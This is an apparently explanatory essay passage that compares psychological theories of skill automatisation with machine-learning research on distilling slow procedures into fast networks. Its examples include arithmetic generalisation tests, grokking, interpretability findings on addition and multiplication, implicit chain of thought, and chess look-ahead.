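A person with no stored answer to P + 5 can still count, slowly but correctly. A distilled model can do this only if it has retained the algorithm. Otherwise it answers P + 5 as quickly as A + 5, and the answer may be wrong.

In a transfer test, psychologists could measure how much time each extra step added. A network that answers in a single pass takes about as long on a hard question as on an easy one, so researchers have to look at its mistakes instead. Rickard's students also made more mistakes on new problems after they had come to rely on memory, but they could still calculate, and most of their answers were right.

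Evans and colleagues suggested a system that would use the fast, distilled model when that model was confident, and otherwise split the question up and call the model several times. This resembles the human choice between remembering and counting. But in Logan's race, counting wins by default when there is no memory of the item, whereas the proposed system needs a model whose confidence reliably falls when its answer is likely to be wrong. Evans and colleagues expected distillation errors to be larger for questions unlike those in training, and a model could easily be overconfident about such questions.

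### Adding numbers up to 999

Addition shows what each account predicts for new inputs. Suppose the slow process adds two numbers from 0 to 999 column by column, using a weaker model for each single-digit sum and keeping track of the carries. It answers a random 10% of the 1,000,000 ordered pairs, and a network learns to give those answers directly. The other 900,000 pairs are new inputs for the network.

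The obvious test is to try some of the other 900,000 pairs. A table of answers would fail, though it might get about 10% right if it ignored the order of the numbers, because the network would have seen about a tenth of these pairs in reverse, such as 305 + 412 instead of 412 + 305.

But the test can't distinguish interpolation from a procedure. Each held-out pair, except for a few at the edges, has 5 × 5 − 1 = 24 neighbours, meaning pairs in which neither number differs from its own by more than 2. Each neighbour had a 90% chance of being left out of training, so the probability that all 24 were left out is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. About 92% of these held-out pairs therefore have a close neighbour in the training data. The neighbours' sums are within 4 of the right answer, so a model that adjusts for small differences could do very well without a procedure for addition.

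A harder test is to remove a whole block of neighbouring pairs before training, a design that Hu and colleagues used to study trained networks. Suppose the block contains every pair in which both numbers are from 410 to 450, which is 41 × 41 = 1,681 pairs, counting both orders. The pair 430 + 430 is at the centre of the block, and every training pair has at least one number that differs from 430 by 21 or more. The sums just outside the block range from 818 to 902, so a blend of them could easily miss 860. A model that adds by columns should still get 860, because it will have seen 4 + 4 in the hundreds column and 3 + 3 in the tens column in many other sums.

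Failure on the held-out block is more informative than success, because addition is so regular that a model could answer the missing pairs from the pattern that sums rise by one whenever either number does. The test also assumes that numbers close in size are similar to each other. A network that processes numbers as digits may represent 430 as more similar to 930 than to 429, so removing the block would still leave many similar pairs in the training data. Logan's critics faced the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a new item.

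Two further tests use unusual sums. One uses four-digit numbers, such as 4,382 + 2,915. The other uses long carries, where a carry starts in the last column and passes through all three, as in 457 + 543 = 1,000. This requires the last digits to add up to at least 10 (45 of the 100 possible pairs) and the digits in each of the other columns to add up to exactly 9 (10 of 100). Such sums make up 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45% of all pairs, or 4,500 in total, with about 450 in the training data. A network that got all of them wrong could still score 99.55% on random pairs.

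For the fourth explanation, suppose the network works out each digit of the answer from its own column and the three columns to the right. This always gives the right answer for three-digit numbers, so testing with numbers up to 999 could not distinguish it from the full procedure. With four-digit numbers, it would fail only when a carry has to travel through four columns, as in 4,567 + 5,433, which happens in fewer than one sum in 2,000.

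| What the model learned | Random held-out pairs | Centre of the removed block | Four-digit numbers | Long carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | Wrong, except perhaps for reversed pairs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong unless in training |
| Interpolation | Mostly right or close | Often wrong | Wrong | Worse than on other pairs |
| Column-by-column procedure | Right | Right | Right if it can add another column | Right within the lengths it can handle |
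| Method that looks three columns to the right | Right | Right | Nearly always right | Right across three columns, wrong across four |

Interpolation should do poorly on long carries because a small change in the question alters every digit of the answer. For example, 457 + 542 is 999, but 457 + 543 is 1,000. A network that produces one digit at a time could mix the two answers and give 1,099.

The four-digit test is the hardest to interpret. Success would be strong evidence of a general method, but a model that fails might still have a general method for three-digit numbers. Its training included no digits in the thousands column, and it may have compiled the procedure for three columns only, much as Anderson's rules can become tied to the material a person practised.

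Rare failures would matter in the next round of amplification. Suppose that round adds six-digit numbers by splitting each sum into two three-digit sums, and the network fails on every long carry. Even if the slow process combined the two halves perfectly, about 0.9% of the new training answers would be wrong. Running several copies of the network and taking the most common answer would catch random errors, but not these, because every copy would make the same mistake.

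## 2021 to 2026, networks trained on answers alone

The predictions for sums up to 999 assumed a network that gets all its training examples right, but many distilled networks get some wrong. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to copy other networks and found large disagreements between the copies and the originals, sometimes even on the training examples.

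The teacher is the original network, and the student is the network that learns from it. Fidelity is how often the student gives the same answer as the teacher, and accuracy is how often it gives the right answer. A perfect copy of a teacher that is 70% accurate would have 100% fidelity but only 70% accuracy, because it would repeat all of the teacher's mistakes.

Copying worked well on an easy task, reading handwritten digits. The teacher, a small network, learned the task from 200 images. A student of the same design, trained on enough further images labelled by the teacher, agreed with it on over 99% of new images. Copying worked much less well with a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Even with the largest training set, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of new photographs. With smaller sets, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so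 it had not copied the teacher faithfully.

The student had the same design as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher exactly by having the same weights (adjustable numbers). Lack of capacity therefore can't explain the failure, which Stanton and colleagues traced mainly to training. In a simpler test, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, but a mixture with 25% teacher weights was not enough.

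High agreement is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because two accurate networks will agree on most questions anyway. Students trained by a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

These were mostly image classifiers, and the students learned from the probability the teacher gave to every category, which is more information than the answer alone. The teachers also answered in a single pass, so they had no slow procedure to teach. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar gap in language models, where students that agreed more with their teachers were not reliably better at the tasks. But it measured agreement by how similar the responses were, and two models can reach similar responses in different ways.

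### A block missing from the middle

A network trained only on questions and answers has no information about how anyone worked the answers out. Training on correct sums is therefore equivalent to distilling a slow procedure that never makes a mistake. Such experiments can test whether the network learns a general method.

Hu and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When trained on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained it on more than 95% of the sums, leaving out only a block of 441 around 50 + 50. The model answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle. The same pattern appeared in addition modulo 113, in base-9 addition and in a task with the formula a + 2b + 3.

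When the block was only about 10 numbers wide, every missing sum was close to a training sum, and GPT-2 got everything right. Larger blocks lowered accuracy, as expected if the model was interpolating among similar sums.

One series of errors shows what may be going wrong. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on base-9 addition from random starting weights. In base 9, the number after 388 is 400. The model correctly gave 400 + 388 as 788, but it gave 400 + 400 as 500 instead of 800, 400 + 401 as 501, and 400 + 402 as 502. In each wrong answer, only the first digit was wrong.

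Larger models that had already learned from ordinary text did better:

| Model and training | Task | Result on the missing block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, from random weights | Base-9 addition | 30% correct, compared with 92% on a random split |
| Llama-2-7B, already trained on text | Base-9 addition | No obvious hole |
| Llama-2-7B, already trained on text | Base-9 addition with the letters A to I as digits | A hole |
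| GPT-3.5, already trained on text | Base-9 addition | 97.5% correct, compared with 99.98% on a random split |

The result with letters is the most informative, because someone who understood base-9 addition could cope with new symbols, if slowly. Llama-2-7B had learned something from text that helped it fill the block, but only with familiar digits. Its method for ordinary digits was not fully general either, since after training on shorter numbers it got 92% of four-digit sums right but only 51% of six-digit ones.

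Hu and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 also relied on similar cases, because its few errors clustered inside the block. The errors do suggest that it needed some of the missing examples. But the block was 300 numbers wide, and a model that blended the answers to nearby sums should have failed on far more than 2.5% of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. That would explain the result, but if a model can draw on cases at any distance, the account no longer predicts failures inside the block. Nosofsky and Palmeri's model has the same weakness if researchers choose its constant c after seeing the data.

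For amplification, 97.5% might still not be good enough, and a test on random pairs alone would have missed the problem.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Other networks do learn a general method, though it can take them a long time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on tables of arithmetic modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock. Five hours after 9 is 2 on a 12-hour clock, and modulo 97 the numbers go back to 0 after 96. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input contained no digits and nothing to show that 5 comes after 4.

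One network learned modular division from half of the table. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all the training problems right, but its answers to the other problems were no better than guesses, and they improved very little until step 100,000. Its accuracy on those problems then rose, and was close to perfect after about a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

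An engineer who stopped training after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had learned a table of answers. The long delay before it could solve new problems was an extreme case. Accuracy on new problems rose at nearly the same time as accuracy on the training problems when there was more training data, and the delay grew quickly as the data shrank. In one task, near the smallest amount of data that worked, removing 1% of the data increased the time needed to solve new problems by 40 to 50%.

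The networks did not generalise on some operations. One trained on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y still couldn't fill in the rest within the allotted 100,000 steps. It may have needed longer, but a network can evidently reproduce every answer it has seen without finding the rule behind them.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the internal computations of such a network to see what it had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It fitted the training sums early on, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it could also answer the rest.

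The network adds by rotating around a circle, as if the numbers 0 to 112 were spaced evenly around a clock face. To add 60 and 70, it turns 60 places and then another 70. Those 130 places are one full turn of 113 and 17 more, so the answer is 17.

In the network, each number a becomes a pair of values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on the circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The network multiplies the values for the two numbers and combines them using a standard identity:

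cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer modulo 113. The method doesn't require carrying or checking whether the total has passed 112, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

A single circle would not clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. The network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 is almost a whole number of turns away from the right one, so it scores 0.998, but on the second it scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one only about 1.4.

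Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The five frequencies appeared throughout the network's weights and activity. A formula involving only one of the five closely matched the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. The best evidence came from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. A network that blended the answers to similar sums would not be expected to behave this way.

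So this network learned a general method, but surely not the one that produced its training answers, since a computer normally finds 60 + 70 modulo 113 by adding the numbers and subtracting 113. The fourth possibility for a distilled model is just this, a different method that gives the same answers. Here the new method works for every possible input, so no accuracy test could distinguish the two.

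### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circular method during training by removing the five frequencies and measuring how many more mistakes the network made on its training sums. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network was memorising and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it relied on them increasingly, but still did badly on new sums. It became accurate on new sums only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when it also lost most of what it had memorised.

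The method had therefore formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. Similarly, in Rickard's theory, the direct link to an answer forms gradually before a person starts to use it.

The memorised answers probably faded because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The circular method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did, so weight decay favoured it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, though Power and colleagues had seen grokking in modular division without it. In Logan's theory, people move instead from a general method to memory, and nothing like weight decay acts against their stored answers.

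Longer training can produce a general method in a network, but it can also replace one with memorisation. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which a transformer was trained to predict the next item in sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. The network could use the frequencies in the sequence so far, which would work for any process, or it could identify which training process had produced the sequence and use what it had memorised about that process. With an intermediate number of training processes, the network first learned the general method and later overfitted to those processes.

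### How dependable is the general method?

In grokking experiments, researchers usually choose at random which problems to leave out of training, which makes the test easy. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated one such experiment, on addition modulo 59, but left out a block of problems about 16 numbers wide. All five networks they trained on the remaining 92% of the table got some of the problems in that block wrong. The same kind of network answered every problem correctly after training on a random 80% of the table.

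This is surprising if the networks had learned to add on a circle, since that method doesn't depend on having seen similar sums. They may not have learned it fully, or may have learned a version that was accurate only where training had corrected it. We can't tell which from their accuracy alone. Either way, finding a general algorithm in one network doesn't guarantee that another network of the same design will learn it from a different selection of examples.

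Training settings also matter. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing these settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same modular sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies simpler, two-layer networks and attributes which frequencies they learn to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, named for the role of lucky starting weights.

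### Arithmetic in large language models

Each of these small networks learned only one operation, whereas large language models pick up arithmetic from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 do arithmetic. They gave the models no extra arithmetic training and concentrated on the 8-billion-parameter model.

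To find which components mattered, the researchers gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, they counted the component as important. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron was active for subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the score of every number in that range. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to find the range, without the exact answer. Other neurons responded to whether a number was even, or to other patterns in the two numbers.

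Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8, because the last digits are 6 and 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both. A third rule that favours numbers from 140 to 165 leaves 158, the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the rules' effects add up regardless of order.

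A bag of heuristics differs from a table of answers because each rule covers many problems, including problems absent from the model's training data. About half a million pairs of whole numbers have a total of no more than 1,000, and a few rules about ranges and last digits can cover all of them. The bag of heuristics also differs from the method taught in schools, in which each column depends on the carry from the one before. The heuristics pass no carry between columns, and their votes are not guaranteed to single out the right number.

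Switching off the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the problems that the rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. It probably did not fall to zero because other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off the neurons for several of the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

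The model's mistakes also fit the account fairly well. The problems it got wrong had no fewer relevant neurons than those it got right, but on average the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. A model following a procedure would be more likely to fail at a particular step, such as a carry.

Nikankin and colleagues had to define the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge some risk that researchers who do this will find the rules they look for. These models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that received 2, 2 and 6 separately might learn to add by columns more easily.

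Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how one of its own models adds numbers in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces parts of a model with more interpretable parts that approximate them and traces how the replacement parts affect one another. In a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the blogger ht0324 reports that the study found heuristics and features that work like small lookup tables, not a standard algorithm. One such feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5.

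A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to work out a small sum. If a model estimates 36 + 59 as about 93 and computes the last digit as 5, the answer must be 95, because 85 and 105 are too far from 93. The estimate has to be within 4 of the right answer however large the numbers are. For two six-digit numbers, that means being accurate to within a few parts in a million, so this method would work very well on short sums but fail on long ones.

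### No sign of an earlier method

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The heuristics developed gradually. In every copy, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the model seems to have relied on heuristics throughout this period. This differs from grokking, in which a general method replaces memorised answers. However, the earliest copy could already do arithmetic fairly well, so the model may have used a different method before then.

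The difference in training may explain this. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, with weight decay pushing it towards a compact solution. A language model is trained on sums scattered through a huge amount of text, and rough rules may reduce its errors so much that a better method would add little. If so, a model distilled on one narrow task for a very long time is more likely to find a general method than one trained on many tasks at once. None of these experiments tested this directly.

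### Rules, examples and where the information is

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) addresses a question very close to the one that divided Logan and Anderson. It distinguishes rule-based generalisation, in which a model applies a simple rule, from exemplar-based generalisation, in which it compares a new item with examples it has seen. Suppose every red object in the examples belongs to group A, and a new red object otherwise looks like the members of group B. A rule-based model will put it in A, while an exemplar-based model will put it in B because of its overall resemblance to that group.

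Transformers trained on artificial data tended to follow rules when they had learned the examples during training and stored the information in their weights, but they mostly relied on resemblance to the examples when those were in the prompt. Models trained on ordinary language followed rules to a significant extent even with examples in the prompt, and larger models did so more.

Distillation puts information into the weights, so this result gives some reason to expect that a distilled model will learn a rule. It seems to conflict with the holes that Hu and colleagues found, since GPT-2 also learned its sums through training. But a rule about one feature of an object is much simpler than a procedure with carries, and a network may well generalize by rule only when the rule is simple enough.

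Examples in the prompt don't always lead large language models to a rule either. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five of which differed from the test problem by one digit. In all 14 problems they analysed, these similar examples helped more than the other five. The researchers had chosen problems that the model could hardly ever solve without examples, which may be why it depended on close matches.

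### Giving the model the rule

If answers alone don't reliably teach a procedure, one remedy is to supply it. Hu and colleagues put a short program for adding digit by digit into the prompt, then trained models to quote each line of the program as they applied it and to write down the result before going on.

They trained on numbers of up to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got about 90% of nine-digit sums right. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right after only 100 training examples, though it could already answer 46% of fifteen-digit sums directly. The models always chose the right line of the program to apply next, and the remaining errors were slips in carrying out a step, such as removing two digits from the end of a number instead of one.

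In Anderson's terms, these models resemble beginners who still recite the instructions. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the models no longer quoted the program's lines as they worked. They could follow the procedure on longer numbers only by writing out every step, which gives up the speed that distillation is supposed to provide.

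## 2023 to 2026, networks trained to drop the written steps

The models that Hu and colleagues trained could add longer numbers only while they wrote out every step. In another kind of training, a network first learns to produce a chain of thought, the intermediate steps between a question and its answer, and then learns to answer with fewer of those steps or none. This kind of training most resembles Anderson's compilation, because the learner starts with the slow method and practice shortens it.

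*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early version that used three networks. A teacher learned to write out its steps, and a second network learned to predict the teacher's internal activity from the question alone. A student could then use the predicted activity to answer without writing out the steps.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber found a simpler method that worked much better. They trained GPT-2 Small to multiply by the method taught in schools. For 12 × 34, it learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408. It wrote every number starting with the ones digit, which makes carrying easier.

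Once the model could do this, Deng and colleagues began deleting the written steps from the training examples, starting with the first symbols. They deleted eight more symbols in each pass through the data, until only questions and answers remained. The steps for two nine-digit numbers take up 246 symbols, so the model had about thirty passes to adjust.

| Digits in each number | Writes out all the steps | Trained on answers alone | Steps removed gradually |
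|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

With nine-digit numbers, the model that had dropped its steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. The earlier method with a teacher had reached 97% accuracy with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers.

The model can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and it trained on 808,000 examples. Blending the answers to similar questions would not work either, because the middle digits of a product can change a lot when one of the numbers changes slightly. For example, 4,382 × 2,915 is 12,773,530, but 4,383 × 2,915 is 12,776,445. This is good evidence that the model learned a general method for numbers of the length it practised. Deng and colleagues tested each model only on the length it had trained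 on, so their tests don't show whether the method extends to longer numbers.

The gradual schedule is a little like production compilation, but Deng and colleagues' model seems to have shortened its method without tying it to particular problems.

The training was fragile, though. With seven-digit numbers, it failed when the researchers removed sixteen symbols per pass instead of eight. It also went much worse when they removed the steps from the end instead of the beginning. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seeds, one learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. With eleven-digit numbers, the model could drop only some of its steps, but it then got over 70% of the answers right at four times the speed of writing everything out.

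Results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, got 68% right when it wrote out its steps, 51% after training that gradually removed them, and 38% after training on answers alone. Phi-3, about half that size, got 74%, 31% and 28%, so gradually removing the steps eliminated almost all of their benefit.

Later methods differ mainly in how closely they guide the hidden reasoning. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut guides it with only the final answer, while CODI distils the whole course of the reasoning. SIM-CoT itself gives the model a target for each internal step, which is meant to make training more stable.

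### What the multiplication network computes

The accuracy figures don't show whether the model still goes through the written steps internally. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller, two-layer network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, gradually removing the steps. It got all 1,000 new products right, while the same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right.

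The written steps in the training data set out long multiplication row by row, which is one of two common ways to organise it. Each row is the whole first number multiplied by one digit of the second. For 27 × 48, the rows are 27 × 8 = 216 and 27 × 40 = 1,080, which add up to 1,296.

The other way goes column by column. The ones column is 7 × 8 = 56, so the person writes 6 and carries 5. The tens column is 2 × 8 + 7 × 4 = 44, plus the carried 5, which makes 49, so she writes 9 and carries 4. The hundreds column is 2 × 4 = 8, plus 4, which makes 12, and the answer is again 1,296. In general, if a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, the running total for column k is

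ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest is the next carry.

Bai and colleagues had three kinds of evidence that the successful network works with these column totals:

- They changed one digit of a question at random and measured how the network's scores for each digit of the answer shifted. In the successful network, the answer's digits responded to the digits that ought to affect them. In the other network, some of these links to the middle digits were missing.
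- They trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to find ĉₖ. Its errors were much smaller in the successful network.
- They traced the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Parts of the first layer each picked out a pair of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their product. When the network came to write a digit of the answer, the second layer collected the pairs needed for that column.

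The network also represents digits with waves of several frequencies, much like the network that learned to add on a circle. The ten digits form two pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern in the network that failed.

So the network seems to have learned a slightly different version of long multiplication from the one it practised writing. Both versions multiply single digits and carry, but the network groups the products by column, while the written steps grouped them by row. In the example, the running total of 49 appears nowhere in the written rows. Bai and colleagues do not make this comparison. They searched for column totals but not for rows, so the network may compute some row products too. A probe can also find information that a network doesn't use. The evidence from attention makes the column account more likely, but it is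 less direct than Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the circular method, which came from removing parts of the computation.

This result doesn't fit Anderson's theory neatly. Compilation should merge the practised steps and keep their order, whereas this network appears to have reorganised them. The written steps evidently helped it learn a general method, but did not determine which method it learned.

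### Why the answers alone were not enough

The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the ones, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leading digit, and neither did a network with twelve layers.

The number of products behind each digit helps to explain this. The ones digit depends on one product of single digits, the tens digit on three, the hundreds digit on six and the thousands digit on ten. The leading digit is presumably easier because the rough size of the two numbers usually determines it. A network that uses only some of the ten products may still get the thousands digit wrong most of the time, so the small changes that training makes barely improve its answers.

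To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer network to predict the running total ĉₖ as well as each digit of the answer. It was trained without any written steps, but it got 99% of the products right. It used attention in a similar way to the first successful network, though one part of it attended to all the relevant digits at once. The network was therefore large enough to multiply but had lacked guidance about the intermediate values. The researchers had to know a suitable intermediate value in advance, which would be harder for most of the questions people want to distil.

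Training on answers alone does not always fail. Deng and colleagues got 29% with four-digit numbers, using a larger network that had already learned from text and ten times as many examples. They also describe earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without writing out steps, after training on a mixture of shorter and longer numbers. The shorter numbers may have let that model learn the method in stages. Bai and colleagues have therefore explained why one common way of training fails, but choosing the examples differently may avoid the problem.

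*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the numbers are written. In a single line of symbols, digits that belong to the same column may be far apart. When the products of single digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby entries, and 321 parameters are enough. This suggests that multiplication itself is not especially hard for a network, although laying out the grid already supplies much of the method.

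### Dropping all the steps at once

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried a quicker approach on a wider range of tasks. The title's terms come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They also compared their method to automaticity, using the example of a driver whose route to work becomes "compiled" with practice.

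Researchers had one language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, answer questions by a slow method. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to give those answers directly. In the slow method for two tasks, the model rephrased the question before answering it. For trivia questions that contained biased information, it first rewrote the question without the bias. To judge which of two responses was better, it listed several criteria, scored the responses on each one separately and averaged the scores, much as amplification splits up a question.

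| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of some words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin ends after several people may have flipped it | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia questions that contain biased information | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge two responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

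Distillation worked on the first four tasks and failed completely on the last. It succeeded partly because of how the training answers were selected. In the task with letters, the distilled model got more than twice as many right as the slow method, so it can't simply have copied that method. When Yu and colleagues skipped the selection, the distilled model's accuracy was 87.5%. Training the model on its own direct answers, selected in the same way, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5% without the slow method. This suggests that the model could already do much of the task and needed to learn what the question required.

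It is also unclear how much of the reasoning moved inside the model in that task, because its answers still averaged about 25 symbols, enough to name the last letter of each word before joining them. The judging task is better evidence, because the output fell from more than 2,000 symbols to four. On a second set of questions, from a different source than its training data, the distilled judge agreed with people 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method and 28.1% for direct answers.

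Unlike the other tasks, mathematics problems usually have steps that each need the result of the one before. Yu and colleagues concluded that these problems require a very different kind of reasoning. They may be right, but they also had only 7,461 training examples, about 43% of which had wrong answers. Deng and colleagues had about 378,000 examples of the same kind of problem, and their Mistral 7B model reached 38% accuracy even when trained on answers alone. Because the two studies used different models, comparing them can't show how much of the failure was due to the data and how much to dropping the steps all at once.

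### A chess network trained on a search engine's evaluations

Chess is a harder test because good play often depends on working out what will happen several moves later. A chess engine does this by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distil the results of such a search into a network that does not search.

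Researchers took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, evaluate every legal move for 0.05 seconds each. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network rates every legal move and chooses the highest-rated one.

In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. By the usual formula, a player rated 414 points below an opponent should score about 8% against them. Stockfish also helped the network finish games it had almost won, by choosing among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five more than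 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed.

The network found the whole winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not explain its play, and that a network can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based algorithm.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second does not follow from it. Like the Hex network, this one may have learned only which patterns tend to be good. It could solve a whole puzzle without a plan, because it receives the new position before each of its moves and can rate the moves again. Among small networks of equal size, those with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for one with two layers. More layers would help a network look ahead step by step, but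 they could also help it recognise more complicated patterns.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Evidence of internal look-ahead has to come from the network's computations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found such evidence in Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine. They studied only the network that proposes its moves, without the search that normally accompanies it. This network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so it too is a distilled model.

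Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have information about the later rook move to h4 and need that information to choose the knight move.

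They tested this by changing one piece on the board in a way that affected the best move, then copying the network's internal activity for a single square from the altered position into the original one. Copying the activity for the square where White's second move would land reduced Leela's preference for the right first move by, on average, the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

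Two further tests supported this. Leela has an attention link that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The strength of this link is one number out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero cut the network's preference for the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict White's second move with 92% accuracy from the network's activity before the first move. A similar probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

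Jenner and colleagues interfered with the computation as well as reading information from it, so this is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than good play alone. But they chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and Leela may play most ordinary positions by recognising patterns. They also examined only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela considers more than one line and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies greatly between positions. Ruoss and colleagues' network is similar in design and strength, so it may look ahead too, but these experiments did not test it.

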